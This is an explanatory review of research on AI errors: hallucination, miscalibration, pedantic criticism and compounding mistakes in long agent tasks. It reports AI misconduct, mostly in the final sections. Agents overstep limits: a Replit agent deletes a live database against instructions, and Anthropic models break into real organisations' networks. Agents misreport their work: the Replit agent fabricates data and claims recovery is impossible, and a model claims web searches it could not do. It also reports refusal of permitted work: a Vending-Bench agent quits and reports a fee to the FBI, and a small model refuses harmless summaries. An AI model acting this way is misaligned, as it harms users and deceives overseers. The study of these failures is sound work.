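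Later studies looked at what developers do with AI comments in ordinary projects. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 AI review tools on GitHub, a site where developers store code and review each other's changes. The researchers compared the code before and after each comment from the four tools with enough usable comments, and from human reviewers on the same projects. They used language models to decide whether each comment was specific enough to act on and whether the developers had dealt with at least part of it.

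| Source of comments | Comments | Specific enough to act on | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 60% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 80% | 0.9% |
| ai-pr-reviewer | 713 | 77% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 94% | 6.5% |
| People | 1,166 | 80% | 60.0% |

Vague comments explain little of the gap between tools and people. Developers acted on at most a quarter of the specific comments from any tool, compared with three-quarters of those from people. The first two tools comment on a whole file, and the other two on a block of changed lines. Developers were also more likely to act on comments that were short, included a code snippet, or came from a tool that someone had deliberately started.

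A low rate may mean that the comments were wrong, or that developers had stopped reading a tool that comments on every change, so it doesn't show that the comments were trivial. The tools also ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era, so the figures are weak evidence about AI reviewers in 2026.

AI reviewers do much better in other studies, partly because those studies count different things. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved. But *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between closing a discussion, applying a suggested edit and repairing the problem. A developer can mark a comment as resolved just to clear it from the screen.

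*Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a study at Mozilla and Ubisoft in which AI comments led to revisions as often as human ones. The comparison covers only AI comments that reviewers had already accepted, so it suggests that those comments are useful but doesn't show how many bad ones the reviewers had to read to find them.

Developers have mixed opinions of AI code review. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar worried about false positives and whether they could trust the tool. After trying two versions, they generally preferred to have the AI review first, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

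Newer tools may save time in some projects. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares three groups of projects before and after they adopted AI reviewers. In two groups, the time needed to review a thousand lines of code fell by 2.5 and 4.5 days. The third group, which had adopted AI reviewers earliest, showed no significant change in speed and more signs of poor reviewing practice than before.

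None of these rates measures severity directly. A developer may fix a typo within seconds because it is easy but leave a harder design flaw for months, so a tool that raised only trivial faults could have a high rate of resolved comments. To measure pedantry in code review, experts would have to rate each comment for significance, as the scientists did for peer reviews.

### Pedantry in conversation

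A chatbot can be pedantic even when no one has asked it to find faults, though the evidence for this is anecdotal. In *ChatGPT Pedantacy Problems*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes telling ChatGPT that small Qwen models were notoriously unstable and that one of them, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, had just repeated a long input word for word.

ChatGPT replied that one odd result didn't justify the general claim, and gave several reasons. It then added "one correction", but this was a question about whether the user had the model's name right. The user complained that the reply "framed it in a way where it implies that I am wrong".

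The first objection is logically fair, but the user mainly wanted to share something funny or annoying, and the reply treated it as a research claim. The second objection is worse, because Qwen 3.5 is a real family of models and LeGris and colleagues tested a larger member of it. ChatGPT seems to have doubted a detail because it was unfamiliar, and then presented the doubt as the user's mistake.

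One complaint can't show how often this happens or whether newer models do it less. People are also more likely to post about an irritating reply than a sensible one. Researchers could test this fairly easily by putting harmless slips into some ordinary messages, leaving others correct, and counting how often a model objects to each kind. Some users want corrections that others find pedantic, so the test would also have to record what each user had asked for.

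### Fixes and what they cost

The simplest fix is to tell the model to leave out minor points or to limit how many points it can raise. Both reduce trivia, but they can also remove real faults. Kim and colleagues' benchmark, PeerReview Bench, which covers 78 of the 82 papers, gives some idea of this loss. It measures recall, the share of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms that the AI reviewer also raised, and precision, the share of the AI reviewer's own criticisms that an AI judge rated fully positive.

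| Reviewer | Limit per paper | Average raised | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in OpenAIReview | None | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5 | 4.2 | 53.4% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 3.3 | 59.6% | 13.9% |

Raising the limit from five to 15 increased GPT-5.4's recall by almost 16 percentage points without lowering its precision. In the Claude rows, OpenAIReview, a separate reviewing service, raised about four times as many points with the same model, but its recall was only two percentage points higher and its precision was 14 percentage points lower. The two services use different instructions as well as different limits, so the limit may not be the whole cause. Still, the right limit clearly depends on the system.

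Newer models don't reliably avoid the trade-off. Gemini 3.1 Pro was somewhat more precise than Gemini 3.0 Pro but found far fewer of the faults that people had found. GPT-5.4 was also more precise than GPT-5.2 but had lower recall. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly less precise than Opus 4.5 and had almost the same recall.

The precision figures are probably too high. The AI judge rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, whereas the scientists gave only 60.0% that rating on nearly the same papers. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the two figures were much closer, at 53.4% and 50.2%. The judge may therefore have missed some of the trivial criticisms that came with GPT-5.4's higher limit. Recall is also imperfect, because it doesn't count real faults that the human reviewers overlooked.

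Kim and colleagues tried other remedies in their own reviewing service. Its severity ratings account for limitations that authors have already admitted. It also suggests a specific edit for each criticism and lets authors argue back, after which the AI defends or concedes the point. These features address the complaints about harshness more directly than a limit does, but the benchmark scores are for the whole service, so they don't show whether any one feature helped.

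Using several AI reviewers recovers some of the missed faults. One AI reviewer raised 36.3% of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms, and three together raised 59.2%. But two different AI reviewers made the same point in about 21% of comparisons between their criticisms, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. If three models all rate the same gap as serious, they may just be missing the same knowledge of the field.

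Another option is to have the model report every fault it finds, ranked by importance, so that nothing is left out and the reader can stop early. This works only if the ranking is good. GPT-5 rarely ranked the planted error first in the FLAWS benchmark, so a reader who stopped at the first item would usually have missed it.

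## Why wrong details are stated with confidence

Models often state an invented detail as firmly as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A plausible falsehood like this is called a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that learning from text makes some hallucinations unavoidable at first. They think hallucinations persist through later training because tests reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know".

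### Why learning from text leads to false statements

Developers first train a model to imitate a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true.

Their argument compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a mix of statements in which half come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this mix, because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above a fixed threshold, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. A model that sorts badly must also write errors:

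*err* ≥ 2 × *err*IIV − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

- *err* is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- *err*IIV is the share of the mix that the model sorts wrongly. IIV stands for "is it valid".
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid statements and possible errors. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.005.
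- *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training text does.

If a model sorts 20% of birthday statements wrongly and *δ* is 0.02, at least 0.40 − 0.005 − 0.02, or about 37%, of its own statements about birthdays will be false.

The 2 arises because errors make up half of the mix. They have equal shares, so each error's share is 1 / (2|*E*|), which is half the threshold of 1 / |*E*|. A model that mistakes an error for a valid statement must have given it a probability above the threshold, so it writes the error more than twice as often as the error appears in the mix. Valid statements that the model wrongly rejects also lead to errors. A calibrated model produces statements below the threshold about as often as the training text does, but valid statements below the threshold can make up at most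 |*V*| / |*E*| of its output, so the other statements below the threshold must be false.

A model that always output "I don't know" would never be wrong. This is consistent with the inequality, because such a model would have a large *δ* if the training text usually gave a date. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, so a model fresh from pretraining can't avoid errors this way. Calibration in this sense concerns the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, not the confidence expressed in its answers, which later training can change.

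### Facts that appear only once

Models easily learn spelling, which follows rules, and the capital of France, which appears many thousands of times in their training text. A stranger's birthday is harder to get right because it follows no rule and may appear only in one obituary.

For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a floor from the singleton rate, *sr*, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

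*err* ≥ *sr* − 2 / |*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − *δ*

where *N* is the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter when there is little data. With 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the floor is about 18%, but with one million it is only about 8%.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how much the model has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays appear only once in a large sample, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model has to guess those or abstain. The facts that appear once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

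This explains invented dates and names better than it explains other mistakes on details. Models are notorious for inventing references to papers, although most papers appear in many places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They attribute letter-counting errors to poor models as well. In ten attempts to count the D's in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

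### Tests that reward guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to say when it doesn't know something. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model scores best by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give "I don't know" less credit than a fair answer containing false statements.

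In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show how evaluating models for accuracy can favour the worse one. They tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

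The o4-mini model had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the models were told to guess and that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini. Its lower score in the table therefore reflects caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

Rewards during training may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a model will learn to make up detailed falsehoods if its rewards favour long, confident answers over accurate ones.

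### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects to lose 0.2 points and should abstain. A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1, a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9, and a threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy.

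Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The proposal differs from most earlier tests of hallucination because the model is told the penalty, and because the penalty applies to benchmarks that developers already compete on. If the penalty is secret, either a cautious model or a bold one can score higher, depending on the size of the penalty the examiner chose.

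The *Nature* paper tested four leading models on SimpleQA to see how the scoring affects a simple remedy. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, the first answer was kept. Otherwise, it was replaced with "I don't know". The table shows the results with no stated penalty. The rates for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

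| Model | Correct, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who used it would fall on an ordinary leaderboard. When the questions stated the penalty, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With a penalty of zero, the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.)

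Stating the penalty also helped by itself. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, mentioning the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

Even so, all four models were overconfident. Without the check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

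### Objections and early use

The mathematics sets a minimum error rate only for a calibrated model after pretraining, and developers don't release models in that state. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating by replying "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain. It does say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

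The claim that grading makes hallucinations persist has weaker support than the inequality. The experiment shows that a different score would favour a cautious technique, but nobody in the study trained a model under either scoring rule, so it doesn't show that developers would then build more cautious models. Benchmarks also can't be the only incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the SimpleQA questions unanswered.

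Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties but keep guessing when it doesn't. Checking for this would still require tests with no stated penalty.

The rule also treats all wrong answers to a question alike. An invented expansion of an acronym usually does little damage, whereas an overstated weight limit for a lift could kill someone. An examiner could set a higher threshold for a question about the lift, but a long answer may contain both kinds of detail. The rule also gives no credit for a partly hedged answer, such as one that states the year firmly and says the month is a guess.

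A simple error penalty is already in use. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Under this score, guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has a more than 50% chance of being right, a threshold that is too low for many medical or legal questions. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the prompt so the model can take it into account.

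### A model that is always 99% sure

If a model can't be relied on to abstain, the user might ask it how sure it is. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested whether that works for the language model that Apple builds into its devices and offers to app developers. The model has about three billion parameters and can run without a server, so an app may show its answers unchecked.

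On factual questions, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, but only about 29% of its answers were right. Its confidence hardly varied. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning similarly stayed above 99% for most of the games it was about to lose. Pandey and colleagues measured how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model scored 0.47, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

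The wording of the answers was no more helpful. Pandey and colleagues measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging and readability, in 3,019 confident answers. A program trained on these features to pick out the right answers scored only 0.55.

They then looked for a better warning signal, using trivia questions and school mathematics problems. The table gives the AUROC for each.

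| Signal | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Balance of hedging and checking in the reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Agreement among repeated answers was the only signal that worked well on both tasks. Length helped somewhat in mathematics, probably because the model writes more when a problem is hard.

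Pandey and colleagues used agreement as a safeguard by having the model abstain when its five answers differed too much. On 103 factual questions, confident wrong answers fell from 57.3% to 4.9%, but the model answered only 28.2% of the questions. Its accuracy on those was 82.8%, up from 42.7% on the full set. The safeguard removed 54 of the 59 wrong answers and about 20 of the 44 right ones. It also takes five times as much computation, which slows responses and uses more battery on a phone.

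The safeguard worked better on questions with a false premise, such as those about something that doesn't exist. Without it, the model confidently made up an answer to 69% of 110 such questions. On a subset of 76, the safeguard cut that rate from 75.0% to 2.6%. Abstaining is always right on these questions, so the extra caution didn't suppress any correct answers.

Yet the same model refused to summarise 18.4% of 310 harmless texts, while three other small models refused none. Making it more cautious in general would therefore fix the first fault but make it refuse even more harmless texts.

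### What carries over to larger models

Pandey and colleagues treat any extension of their findings beyond the Apple model as conjecture. Stated confidence was just as uninformative in the other three small models, which scored between 0.47 and 0.52, so the problem isn't specific to Apple's model. But it may be less severe in large models. With one exception, the four leading models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, which suggests they can adjust somewhat to the stakes. Pandey and colleagues also report that hedging in the written reasoning is a better signal than length for reasoning models that run on servers, whereas length was the better signal on the device.

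The value of repeated sampling carries over more clearly. Sampling just two answers cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. But the benefit varied, and Claude Opus 4.5 still got about 20% of the questions wrong after the check.

Repeated sampling can catch only mistakes that vary between attempts. In Wunderlich's car wash test, 33 models recommended walking in every run, so a check for agreement would have accepted their wrong answer. Agreement is therefore better evidence of correctness for an obscure date than for a question that misleads a model the same way each time, because a model guessing at a date tends to give different answers.

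### Doubt that never reaches the answer

Reasoning models sometimes express uncertainty in their reasoning and then leave it out of the answer. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) measured how often this happens, using GPT-4.1-mini to check whether each model's reasoning and answer expressed different degrees of certainty. The questions covered college course material, word puzzles and obscure facts, such as how many goals a footballer scored in the Premier League.

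| Certainty differs between reasoning and answer | College questions | Word puzzles | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 46.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 34.7% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.5% | 57.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 7.4% | 63.2% | 67.3% |
| Magistral Medium | 52.5% | 92.4% | 89.6% |

The figures are rough. Each model answered only 39 obscure questions, four times apiece, and an automatic rater may count a doubt as dropped when the model had resolved it. The models also date from 2025. Still, the FlagEval team found few clear errors when they checked a sample of the ratings, and every model showed the mismatch to some degree.

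A model's reasoning and answers can match because both are overconfident. This was often the case with Gemini 2.5 Pro on obscure facts, where the two nearly always matched. A reader who checked the reasoning for doubts would have been falsely reassured. The model never abstained, although 18.6% of its answers were wrong. In about 40% of its responses, it also claimed to have searched the web, which it couldn't do in the test.

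Grading is a plausible reason that a model might express doubt in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. If a benchmark marks only the final answer, a model can express uncertainty in its reasoning without losing points, but may lose a point for expressing it in the answer. The FlagEval team didn't test this explanation. Users can check the reasoning for doubts missing from the answer if the model displays it, but some developers show only a summary.

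### Whether more capable models are better calibrated

Greater capability doesn't reliably bring better calibration. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after the reinforcement learning that made it more useful.

More reasoning can help or hurt. On the FlagEval team's obscure questions, GPT-5-mini abstained less often as its reasoning effort rose, and most of the extra answers were wrong.

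| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 60.3% | 7.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 64.1% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 64.7% | 26.3% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 84.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 71.8% | 20.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 68.6% | 16.7% | 14.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, abstained more often when it reasoned. GPT-5 got far more questions right than GPT-5-mini, but the smaller model's answers were about as reliable. When GPT-5-mini answered at low effort, it was right about 89% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5 at medium effort.

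Overconfidence was severe on harder questions. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and none had reached 30% accuracy. They warn against reading calibration error as a hallucination rate, because a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

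The blog Live in the Future gives second-hand hallucination rates for some 2026 models on a factual test called AA-Omniscience. The rates are 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. They presumably show how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it didn't get right. They can't be shares of all questions, because the blog also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the three on a general index of ability and, if this reading is right, was the least likely to abstain when it didn't have the right answer.

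## How one wrong detail becomes a severe failure

If a task has 100 steps and every one has to be right, a model that gets 99% of steps right will complete the task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is *p*ⁿ. To find how many steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, set *p*ⁿ = *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

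*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, *n* is −0.693 / −0.01005, or just under 69. The table rounds down to whole steps.

| Success per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 37% | 68 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 692 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,053 |

Once errors are rare, making them ten times rarer lets the model complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that accuracy gains that look small on a short test can greatly increase the length of tasks a model can finish. Tasks have to be shorter when the user needs a higher success rate. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has about a 50% chance of completing 68 steps without an error, but a user who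 wants a 90% chance is limited to about 10 steps.

The formula assumes that the model never repairs an error. A 99% model would perform like a 99.9% model if it found and fixed nine out of ten errors before they affected later steps.

It also assumes that every step has the same independent risk of error, which is false if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it will complete 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because the errors are concentrated in the hard half.

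This makes real data difficult to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Under a constant risk, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

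Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. But Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and Zhao's analysis of such runs for five leading models in an older release of METR's data suggests that the risk rises within a task. In a newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

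### Carrying out a plan

An agent can fail at a long task because its plan was bad or because it made a mistake while carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

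In one experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

Models made almost no mistakes when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers, but they had trouble doing both while keeping a running total. Larger models kept going for many more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

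### Errors that lead to more errors

The models also became less accurate as the conversation went on. The conversation's length or the mistakes already in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones, chose how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with another one.

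Increasing model size prevented only the decline caused by length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the earlier turns were correct, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to those turns.

Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning switched on, they were just as accurate on turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. The test counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number, even to a wrong total, so the result doesn't show that the models corrected their earlier errors.

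Telling Gemma3 models to recheck their work helped at first, but the checks soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved when told to do the same, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better, but this is only possible when the task doesn't depend on earlier ones.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the longest list of words that each reasoning model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, these limits would correspond to success rates of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per word. Under that assumption, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per word between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would produce the 18-fold difference in length.

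All of these models date from 2025, and adding up numbers is much simpler than most work people give to agents. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that people can often disagree about which step in such a run was wrong.

### Damage to documents

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found that most of the damage came from a few large errors, though a smooth average can make it look as if errors build up gradually. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked for pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model might split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, a perfect model would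 have returned the original document.

A program scored how much of the content stayed intact, giving more weight to changes that matter. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe lowers the score sharply, while rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms has no effect. Laban and colleagues counted any pair of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points as a critical failure.

| Model | Score lost after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure | Share of loss from critical failures |
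|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.1 points | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.9 points | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 points | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 points | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The failures were spread unevenly. Claude Opus 4.6 had a critical failure in the first pair of 13.7% of its runs. If every later pair had carried the same independent risk, 77% of its runs would have had one by the end, but only about half did. This is probably partly because some kinds of document are much harder than others. Most of the models edited Python code with almost no loss, but did worse on earnings statements and sheet music.

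Each edit took place in a fresh session, so the models never saw their earlier replies, but their errors stayed in the document. Once a model has changed 200 grams to 800, a later session can't recover the original figure unless something else in the document reveals it, so the assumption that errors are never repaired is nearly correct here.

Small effects also grew with the number of edits. Each model received some related documents it didn't need, and removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and 6.3 points after 20. Giving the models basic tools for running code and editing files didn't help.

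Nobody reviewed the edits in this test, and a user who compared each version with the last would catch some of the errors. Models are also improving quickly. The final score of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months. But the remaining errors may be harder to notice, because weaker models mostly deleted material, while the leading ones mostly kept it but introduced errors.

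### The vending machine and the two-dollar fee

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email, and sent instructions to a second program that filled the machine.

Most of the failures began with a delivery date. Suppliers confirmed each order with an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent often treated the goods as delivered. Sometimes the goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the second program reported that there was nothing to put in the machine.

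In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this mistake and also acted as if the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual limit was ten days of unpaid fees. It announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime", and later refused to carry on, saying the matter was now for the police.

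Other models reacted differently to the same mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It then sent daily threats of legal action, with the notice period shrinking from 30 days to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

The wrong date started these failures but doesn't explain why they became so severe. The agent could have waited for the email confirming delivery or checked the stock again that evening. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run after it noticed that the delivery email was dated later than its attempt to fill the machine. The setting also contributed, because the expected date was easy to misread and nobody was there to correct the agent. Instead, it received an automatic message to continue.

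Self-conditioning might explain the escalation, since each alarmed message became part of the text that the model continued. Backlund and Petersson didn't test this, but they found that full memory wasn't enough to explain it. Sonnet kept making sales for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up.

Sonnet was also the best model in the test. It ended its five runs with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended with $476. Nobody lost real money, and the models are from early 2025 or earlier. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer version of the benchmark covers a simulated year.

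### The deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to stop making changes, but it deleted his live database anyway. According to SFist (2025), the agent then made up data and reports and claimed that recovery was impossible.

The first-hand evidence comes mainly from posts by Lemkin and by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Lemkin's screenshots include messages, quoted by Tom's Hardware, in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and run commands without permission. These messages don't show why it deleted the data, because a model asked to explain an action can give a plausible but false explanation.

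Masad's post is more informative about the cause. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes him as saying that an agent working in development had deleted production data (the data in live use), which "should never be possible". This puts most of the blame on the environment the agent worked in. Lemkin's instruction hadn't stopped the agent, but the agent could not have deleted live data without access to it.

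A wrong detail could still have made the damage worse afterwards, because someone who trusted the agent's claim that nothing could be undone might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin seems to have believed the claim, according to The Stack, although Replit's documentation described a way to reverse database changes and Masad said the company had backups.

### A real network mistaken for a simulation

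Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the most serious of these cases. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in closed simulations, and had told the models they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and three models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

One of the models was Claude Mythos 5. Early in the run, it correctly reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation after all. It didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. Both the authorities and the date were real. The model never reconsidered, and it treated later signs of real activity as part of the exercise.

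In another incident, recognising that the target was a real company was not enough to prevent harm. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and continued anyway, in some runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

At first, Anthropic blamed the setting more than the models. Neither it nor its partner had properly checked that the network was closed, and the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed. It now says the models acted recklessly and were biased towards reading the evidence in ways that let them continue.

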